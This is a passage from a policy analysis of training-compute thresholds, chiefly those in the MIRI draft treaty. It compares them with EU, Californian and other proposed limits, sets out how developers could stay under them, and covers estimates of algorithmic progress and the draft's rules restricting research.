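Of the six operations per parameter and token in the usual rule of thumb, two come from predicting the token, since each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes the other four. Llama 3.1, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

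6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This agrees with the figure from Meta that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists.

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in some models are a small share of the total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model above Europe's main legal line of 10²⁵.

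A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the running time and the share of the top speed they actually reach. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand of them running for 30 days at 40% of that speed would do about 10²⁵ operations. The EU accepts either method if the result is accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was slightly over the line. This error is small compared with those in capability tests, and it matters only to developers who train close to the limit.

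### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP can start, the developer's government must report the code, the data and the expected FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. Nobody has to report runs below 10²². A technical body could change these numbers later.

Post-training has its own limit of 10²³ FLOP, which the drafters aimed mainly at models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could not stop people from using those models, but think it could stop anyone from changing them substantially. The draft therefore counts all further training of a model made before the agreement as post-training, even if a company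 calls it a new run.

A fourth limit applies to hardware. Any linked set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the government has declared and inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. Countries would have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them if necessary and register them. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Companies could keep their chips and go on running existing models on them.

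The hardware limit and the training limits work together. Scher and colleagues assume that someone trains with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but let an H100 work twice as fast, and that the chips reach half their top speed. Sixteen of them then do

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that rate they need about 7.3 days to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, larger clusters would take the following times.

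| Limit | 16 H100s | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (approval) | 7.3 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²³ (ban on post-training) | 73 days | 12 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁴ (ban on all training) | 2 years | 117 days | 12 days | 28 hours |

Someone with 16 unregistered chips could therefore secretly complete a training run that needed approval, but would need two years to finish a prohibited one. Sixteen is twice the number of chips that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents as clearly safe, according to the book's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version of the text.

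As the larger clusters in the table show, enforcing the ban would depend heavily on finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can pass for a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and they could reach the prohibited amount in less than four months. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Someone with about 1,000 of those in one place could break the ban in 12 days. To find sites too small for satellites to spot, governments would have to rely on sales records, informants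 and inspections.

The limit is far below the compute used to train some models that people already use. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 66 times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues want a safety margin because nobody knows how much compute would make a model dangerous. They also expect training methods to improve before any agreement takes effect, so that a new model trained at the limit would be more capable than 2025 models trained with the same amount of compute.

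Arms control treaties provide precedents both for using a number and for setting it low. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which left less to argue about than a phrase such as "very large" would have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits so far below existing fleets that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships. The MIRI draft is milder in this respect, because it doesn't require anyone to destroy an existing model.

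With the compute limits, officials also don't have to apply the draft's definition of superintelligence, an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the draft presumes the developer was trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector only needs to establish the number of FLOP used.

### Other lines, proposed and enacted

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP in a 2023 draft treaty. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti co-wrote a year later at ControlAI, sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Others have chosen thresholds in between, and the consequences of crossing them range from having to file paperwork to imprisonment.

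| Text | Line in FLOP | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti–Wasil treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban on developing, possessing or using the system | Proposal |
| | 10²¹ | Developer must show that it follows safety rules | |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | Ban on training | Proposal |
| | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | Ban | Proposal |
| | 10²⁵ | Licence | |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | Ban on training | Proposal |
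| | 10²⁵ | Registration | |
| Sanders-Casar bill | 10²⁵ | Pause until a new department has staff and rules | Bill before Congress |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, precautions, incident reports | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶ | Published safety information, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| 2023 US executive order | 10²⁶ | Reporting to the government | Rescinded |

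The proposals differ by a factor of a thousand mainly because their drafters want to stop at different points. MIRI wants general AI to stop advancing now. Aguirre wants to hold it at roughly human level, so his ban would allow models several times larger than GPT-5. He would also cap an AI system's speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the top speed of about 100,000 H100s. *A Narrow Path* sets its speed limit at a tenth of that.

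Only the European and Californian lines are law, and neither prohibits a training run. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

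The EU also has a lower line, 10²³ FLOP, above which it generally treats a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts compared this line with eight example models, which had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. These models are small by today's standards, but the MIRI draft would have required approval from the American and Chinese inspectors for all eight.

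European and American regulators have so far relied on developers to report their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of these regulators had an independent technical way to check that a figure was accurate or that a company had disclosed all its training runs. Self-reporting is tolerable when a high figure leads to a risk assessment. If it led to a ban, a company would have much more to gain from reporting a false figure, which is why the MIRI draft devotes so many pages to chips and inspectors.

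### From a filter to a prohibition

The main academic argument about compute thresholds dates from 2024 and was about regulation, not a ban. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute was the best available first filter for finding models that deserved a closer look, because it tracked capability reasonably well and regulators could know it early. They did not think it should be the only basis for deciding which precautions a developer had to take. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at Cohere, replied that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly. She argued that small models were already beating much larger ones, so a fixed threshold would soon pick out the wrong models.

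Events since then have supported Hooker's view of fixed numbers. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's line reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the number, but it had not committed to doing so. Heim has continued to work on the problem, for instance by co-authoring *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators lower the line whenever capability tests show that a model has matched the previous best results with less computation.

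The choice of compute threshold matters much more for a ban than for a filter. If a filter picks out a harmless model, its developer fills in forms and the regulator moves on, but a ban would stop the project. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore doesn't extend to the MIRI draft's limit, and Hooker's criticism applies to it more strongly. MIRI can reply that it never meant 10²⁴ to separate dangerous models from safe ones. The limit includes a deliberate margin, and Scher and colleagues accept that it will stop many harmless runs. Hooker's point about small models is harder for them to answer, because the margin shrinks as developers need less computation to reach the same ability.

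### What belongs in the total

Modern models are rarely trained in a single run on text that people wrote. Suppose a company has an old model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to run that model and generate training text, known as synthetic data. It then uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a smaller model on that text. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning, in which the new model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Generating the attempts takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and updating the parameters takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. The new model's total training compute depends on which of these steps the law counts.

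| What the law counts | Total FLOP | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only computation that adjusts the new model's parameters | 8.6 × 10²³ | Lawful | Lawful |
| The attempts as well | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Lawful |
| The writing of the synthetic data as well | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Lawful |
| The old model's training as well | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | Banned | Banned |

**Reinforcement learning.** In this example the attempts take five times as much computation as the adjustments, because the company discards most of them. The MIRI draft lists reinforcement learning as a form of training run and defines a run as the whole process that optimises the parameters, so the attempts probably count. The company would then have used 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which is illegal because the limit is 10²³. If only the adjustments counted, the training would be lawful. Adding a sentence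 to the definition to state that attempts count would remove the doubt. California's law already includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total.

**Distillation and synthetic data.** Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model gains some of the larger model's ability, but an ordinary count of its training compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run has this gap, because generating text for another model is inference, not training. For runs above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would see the data and could refuse approval, but only at their discretion, because the compute used to generate the data would not count toward the limit.

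Aguirre closes the gap in an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*. He counts every computation that could have changed the model's output, including the training of any model that supplied data, tracing back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. This rule is thorough but hard to apply, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot text, often lightly edited, and a developer who trains on it cannot know which models wrote which pages or how much the editors changed. Read strictly, the rule might add the training compute of every major chatbot to the total for a student's small model. A legislator could limit the rule to text that the developer generated or bought for training, which would cover the worst cases and leave records that an auditor could check.

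A company could train a model up to 9 × 10²³ FLOP, save it, and present the next stage as a separate run. The AI Act prevents this by counting the cumulative computation used to train a model. The MIRI draft limits each "training run" and has no explicit rule for adding runs together, although an inspector could treat several stages as one process. Its lower limit on post-training would restrict the second stage to 10²³ FLOP, but a company could still propose a third and a fourth stage. Adding the word "cumulative" to the draft would fix this more reliably than trusting inspectors to notice.

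The chip limit is a backstop here, because 16 H100s need two years to do 10²⁴ operations, however their owner labels the stages of training. It works less well if someone spreads a run over many small sites. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips that work together as one cluster. But the simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* suggest that such a run could exceed 10²⁴ operations without any site being large enough to require monitoring.

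**Number formats.** Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The Miotti–Wasil treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, so a developer who trained entirely in 8-bit could argue that it had used none. Converting by length would count each 8-bit operation as a quarter of a 32-bit one. The MIRI draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two, so a developer gains no allowance by using numbers shorter than 16 bits. California's law also covers integer operations, in case developers abandon floating-point arithmetic.

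A developer can stay below a training-compute threshold by training a model less and letting it work longer on each problem, for example by having it produce a hundred answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answered at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it used more computation at inference. All the compute thresholds that the paper reviews apply only to training. It also cites three other ways to stay below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller ready-made model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging an already trained model.

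Unlike training, extra inference costs the user money again for every problem. A company with a large data centre could afford it, while a hobbyist mostly could not. The MIRI draft would subject that data centre to inspection but allow existing models to run there, so the automated laboratory could do nearly all its work without approaching a training limit. Aguirre's speed limit does apply to inference, but a laboratory could run 50,000 H100s around the clock and still comply.

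### The record run, the protein model and the small team

Compute thresholds work best on the first test case, the record training run. A new record would be far above 10²⁴, so the MIRI draft would ban it, and the company would know this before it bought the chips. Nobody would have to predict what the model could do. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would also stop the run. Whether Aguirre's limit would ban the run depends on its size, but the company could still calculate this in advance. European and Californian law would allow the run but impose extra duties on the company. For someone who fears a sudden takeover, getting an early, definite answer is the main reason to prefer a compute threshold to any test of capability.

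The protein model takes as much computation to train as a leading chatbot, so the MIRI draft bans it by default. The draft provides specific exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. For these, the technical body may allow supervised training runs above 10²⁴ and may presume approval for smaller ones. Either the United States or China could veto an exception. A drug laboratory would presumably get one after a delay, since inspectors could confirm that its data contained only proteins.

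Other medical projects would be harder to judge. A model that advises doctors needs to understand ordinary language, so its developer might train it on much the same text as a chatbot. Whether it deserved a medical exemption would depend on what else it could do, but the drafters chose a compute threshold to avoid having to judge capabilities. The EU handles the protein model more simply, because its rules on general-purpose AI exclude specialised models even above 10²³ FLOP, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. California's law also covers only models designed for general use. The Miotti–Wasil treaty has no exception for specialised models, so it would ban both training and owning the protein model.

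Most of these laws would barely affect the small team. If it trained Llama 3.1 further on eight H100s for three days, at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, it would use about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the amount that needs approval under the MIRI draft. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, somebody who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties under the EU's guidelines only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 6,000 times what the team would use.

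The result changes if the law adds the original training to the team's total. Aguirre's method does this, so the team's model would count as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below his threshold for a ban but above his threshold for registration. The Miotti–Wasil treaty is stricter, since it would forbid the team to possess the original model. Counting the original training better reflects what the team's model can do, but it puts a trivial change, such as teaching the model a company's house style, in the same legal category as training it to work for days without supervision.

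## Dangerous systems trained below the compute line

The small team stays under most compute thresholds because it uses a model that somebody else has already trained. With better training methods, a developer could stay under them even when training a model from scratch.

Researchers describe this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year:

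effective compute = physical compute × gᵗ

Here g is the yearly gain and t is the number of years. Scher and colleagues take g to be 3. A run of 10²² FLOP then matches today's run of 10²⁴ once 3ᵗ reaches 100, which takes

t = log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and doesn't require developers to report runs below 10²² FLOP. If these thresholds stayed fixed, a developer in early 2031 could secretly train a model as capable as the largest one the draft would allow under inspection today.

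### Where the figure of three comes from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023. For each one they knew the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and how well the model predicted passages from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They began with a standard equation for loss:

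loss ≈ E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. They then let N and D count for more with each passing year, as if later developers had bigger models and more text than they really did, and looked for the yearly increase that best fitted the results. After comparing about 90 versions of the equation, they chose one in which the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a yearly gain of 2.7, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. People usually round it to 3.

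Algorithmic progress is uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, though their interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about the average rate. A steady threefold annual gain would give governments plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, but another advance as large as the transformer might give hardly any.

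The study covers only the first large training run, not post-training, and it can't distinguish gains due to better methods from those due to better training text. Its trend implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues observed no gain that large in their data. They also say they have no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one. People who quote the rate as proof that home computers will become dangerous tend to omit this caveat.

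### Estimates from 1.6 to 60

A month after the draft agreement appeared, its first author, Scher, published a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher measured how fast the least compute used to reach it fell among models released between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across score levels was 16-fold per year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement was nearly 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess is a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. A commenter who called the method unreliable still predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the next year at one of these levels.

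*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar exercise, with a median of about 10 and a range from 2 to 400, but describes the method as quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that gain over a year gives a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

Scher's estimate is of how quickly developers can reach an existing level of ability with less compute. Distillation helps them do so, but it doesn't take them beyond the large model they copy. The figure of 20 may therefore be a fair guide to how soon developers will be able to match today's best models while staying under the compute line. It probably overstates how soon they will be able to build superintelligence under the line, because nobody has a superintelligence to copy.

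Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, now guesses a tenfold yearly gain, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This estimate, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, includes post-training. Ho also mentions researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the 2024 study wrongly treated all laboratories as equally good at any given time, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The best evidence for a gain of several-fold a year may be a comparison of two OpenAI models. The open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad exam, which implies a yearly gain of between twofold and fivefold.

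Experiments give lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, retrained models with the public recipes and text collections of each period from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the product of the separate reductions. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses results from contests to train a small model as fast as possible and finds a similar rate, 1.6-fold a year, with data and model size held fixed.

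Patel and Han say their figure is low because they tested only one recipe and one collection of text per period, left out machine-generated text, and worked at a scale where many improvements may not show.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern components from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most components cut the computation needed by less than twofold. The individual savings multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the actual total was 7.9-fold.

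They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network developers used before. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At 10²² FLOP, the computation used to train a notable model in 2023, they extrapolated an advantage of several hundredfold. They estimated that methods improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the improvement came from two changes: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Much of the progress may therefore come from two discoveries whose benefits grow with computing power, rather than from a steady stream of discoveries.

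This offers little reassurance about small actors, because it applies to runs far smaller than anything a law would regulate. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed by only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips. A good gaming computer does perhaps 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so it finishes a run of that size in under two minutes. At the MIRI draft's reporting line of 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of over a thousandfold, so a small team working just below that line would already have most of the benefit.

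Their large figures also rest on a long extrapolation, since they trained no models above about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Ho thinks the dependence on scale is important but doubts that it explains everything, because capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data is the more likely cause of those improvements, which would fit Millidge's (2025) argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*.

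### The price of running a model

A faster rate often cited in this discussion is for the price of using AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

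That is the cost of inference, which can fall because chips get cheaper, companies accept lower profits, or a developer trains a small model for much longer than usual to make it cheap to run. In the last case the price falls while training compute rises, so 13 is the wrong number to use in the formula for a training limit. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware and attributes a fall of about threefold a year to better methods. This matches the 2024 training figure, but probably by coincidence, since one concerns training and the other inference, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out.

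Even the price trend is disputed. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices adjusted for quality fall by only about half each year, and that the cost per completed task has stopped falling because newer models use more tokens.

### A superintelligence on a gaming computer

All these rates describe improvements to roughly the present kind of AI. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects a different kind to need so little hardware that the rates would hardly matter. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that one gaming graphics card will be enough to train human-level AI from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. The large models of that time took roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP. The MIRI draft would not require anyone to report such a run.

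Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building one fit into a fairly small genome, and humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design, without evolving separately for each. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method that nobody has found and that language models lack.

The brain's computation is hard to compare with a computer's, but a common rough estimate is the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and other estimates are a hundred or more times higher or lower. At that rate, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in its first 20 years. A training run of that size would be under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. If the true rate is a hundred times lower, the total is 6 × 10²¹, and a training run of that size would not even need approval.

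People also learn from far fewer words than language models do. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 150 million by the age of 20, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 100,000 times as many tokens. The comparison overstates the gap because people learn much through sight and touch, but it does suggest that models could learn from less data. It is less clear whether developers are making progress on this. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, suspects that recent models have mostly received more and better data and have hardly become better at learning from small amounts of it.

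If Byrnes is right, the number of people able to train a superintelligence would soon reach the tens of thousands, and knowing the location of every large data centre would help governments only slightly. There would also be little time to react, because Byrnes expects no more than 30 person-years of work between the first impressive result and superintelligence. Campaigns against language models might even help the researchers Byrnes considers most dangerous, who can truthfully say that they don't like language models either.

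An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that valuable ideas are rarely overlooked for long, but gives examples such as wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Another objection is that language models will find the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts this and expects them to help researchers only in the way earlier software tools have.

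### Whether a small discovery needs a large computer

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a critic called Ryan argues that a weaker version of any new method would come first and would need a huge cluster. On this view, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with far more chips would have used the same method to automate much of AI research. Ryan points out that today's language models took many years to develop, even though a 30-page guide could explain their core. Another commenter adds that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's method must consist of many parts that were each useful on their own.

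Byrnes answers that the early versions would only do things that language models can already do, so nobody would notice them until the work was nearly finished. A third commenter compares this with copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the modern engine from cruder engines that worked, but a copy may not run until the last piece is in place.

James Tillman of Forethought has argued that researchers without large computers may miss the best ideas, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, including legal ones, could substantially slow the discovery of better methods. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, so a group with a few chips also can't easily tell which of its successes would work at large scale.

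A strict ban might therefore slow the progress that erodes it, and the historical values of g would be too high for a world where nobody could run large experiments. But the ban wouldn't stop all progress. Patel and Han found large gains from data using runs that a gaming computer could finish in about a day, and the MIRI draft lets companies keep running existing models, which can sort and write training text. The ban would also remove the warning that Ryan expects. If a new method first works on a huge cluster, and training on one is illegal, people might not discover the method until it was efficient enough to fit under the limit.

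Automated research could push g the other way. Ho gives about a 15% chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a single year if AI takes over AI research. At that pace, a thousandfold margin would disappear in about seven months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell that gives a reason to doubt such rapid progress. Even millions of automated researchers may be hard to organise, because somebody has to divide the work and combine the results.

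### How long a fixed line lasts

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, so any estimate of how long a compute limit would work depends on a guess. If it would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would stop preventing it once methods became a thousand times more efficient. A gaming computer can do 10²¹ FLOP in about four months, so methods would have to become a million times more efficient before it could train the same system in that time.

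| Yearly gain | Basis | 10²² run matches today's 10²⁴ run | 10²⁴ limit allows the superintelligence | Gaming computer can train it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han's small models | 10.2 years | 15.3 years | 31 years |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2 years | 9.3 years | 19 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 10 | Ho's present guess | 2 years | 3 years | 6 years |
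| 20 | Scher's overall guess for catching up | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 60 | Scher's highest main result | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

Better chips bring the last date forward. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the same amount of money buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. With a yearly gain of 3, that shortens the wait until a gaming computer could train a dangerous system from 12.6 years to about 10. But the table ignores memory, and a gaming card usually has too little to train a large model. Consumers can already run good models, which is much easier than training them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year.

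The last two columns also assume that methods can keep improving. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expects software improvements to yield a 10- to 1,000-fold gain before progress has to wait for new hardware. If the total gain were less than 1,000-fold, better methods alone would never make the 10²⁴ limit in this example obsolete.

Setting the line lower would delay the training of dangerous systems below it by only a few years. Each tenfold cut adds 5.1 years if training efficiency grows 1.57-fold a year, 2.1 years if it grows threefold, and one year if it grows tenfold. The alternative is to keep lowering the line as methods improve, as Yudkowsky proposed for training compute in Time magazine in 2023. If the MIRI draft's hardware limit of 16 H100s had to fall threefold each year, it would reach about five chips after one year and about one chip after two and a half.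 If it had to fall tenfold each year, it would reach one chip in about 14 months. Officials would then have to regulate single chips, and before long ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues call that morally undesirable and doubt that it is possible. They propose restricting the research that makes lowering the line necessary.

Even a fixed line would slow developers greatly at first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Better methods multiply that by three, so effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. If the line held, only the threefold gain from methods would remain, or less if large experiments matter as much as Gundlach and colleagues think. That may leave enough time to test models and revise the line if progress is gradual, but if Byrnes is right, limiting large runs restricts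 the wrong projects.

### The efficient method

The university group in the second test case cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 100. If training efficiency normally triples each year, publishing the group's paper immediately weakens a compute threshold as much as 4.2 years of ordinary progress would, even though the group's own experiments are small and stay far below the threshold.

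A company planning a record training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could use the new method, which needs one-hundredth of the compute, to get the same model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is half the amount that triggers the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. The bill's permanent ban would still apply if the model were a superintelligence, but the company could no longer tell clearly before training whether the bill prohibited the model.

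The MIRI draft offers better protection between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to check that runs in this range use only approved methods, perhaps from a list, so inspectors could refuse the new method. Nobody checks runs below 10²², where a run using the new method could match an older run of 10²⁴. Sixteen unregistered H100s could finish such a run in about a week.

The group may not know how much compute its method would save in a large run, because it has tried the method only on small models. The hundredfold gain might disappear at larger scale or, like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, grow many times larger. A regulator would need to know the gain at that scale to lower the threshold by the right amount, and the only sure way to measure it would be to train a large model with the new method.

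## Restricting research on AI algorithms

A government that cannot lower its compute threshold fast enough could try to stop people from discovering more efficient methods. Article VIII of the MIRI draft defines the research that countries must restrict, and Article IX sets out how they would track researchers and punish violations.

Scher and colleagues argue that AI improves through both computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one would still let it improve through the other. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but claim that nobody can prevent superintelligence without doing so. Someone who thinks superintelligence will need enormous computers whatever the method has much less reason to accept this claim.

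### The wording of Articles VIII and IX

Article VIII restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI" or would make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, across many scattered sites, or for getting round the compute limits
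- advances in making AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Restricting the two hardware categories protects the inspectors' work. A new manufacturing process might let somebody make chips that nobody tracks, and a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity, so it is easier to hide. The list of four categories begins with "includes", so officials could also restrict other kinds of research that met the general test. Scher and colleagues mention brain-inspired AI as a possible addition.

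Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The engineers of the protein model could therefore study protein folding, but they would still need an exception for their very large training run.

A division of the draft's technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Countries would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it, and they would have to prevent prohibited research. Article VIII gives no criterion for choosing between the two, so a researcher could not tell from it whether an experiment would lead to monitoring or prosecution.

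Countries also must not assist prohibited research, and the draft counts funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing as assistance. Scher and colleagues made this list long so that nobody could escape the ban by dividing a project between countries. For example, a company in one country might hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

Under Article IX, each country has an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and imposes penalties. The agency also runs a secure system for reporting restricted discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in some organisations.

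### A list of approved techniques

For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans techniques by default and allows only those on an AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains. Inspectors check the training code against the list before the run starts. An unlisted technique is enough to stop the run, so inspectors do not have to predict whether it is dangerous.

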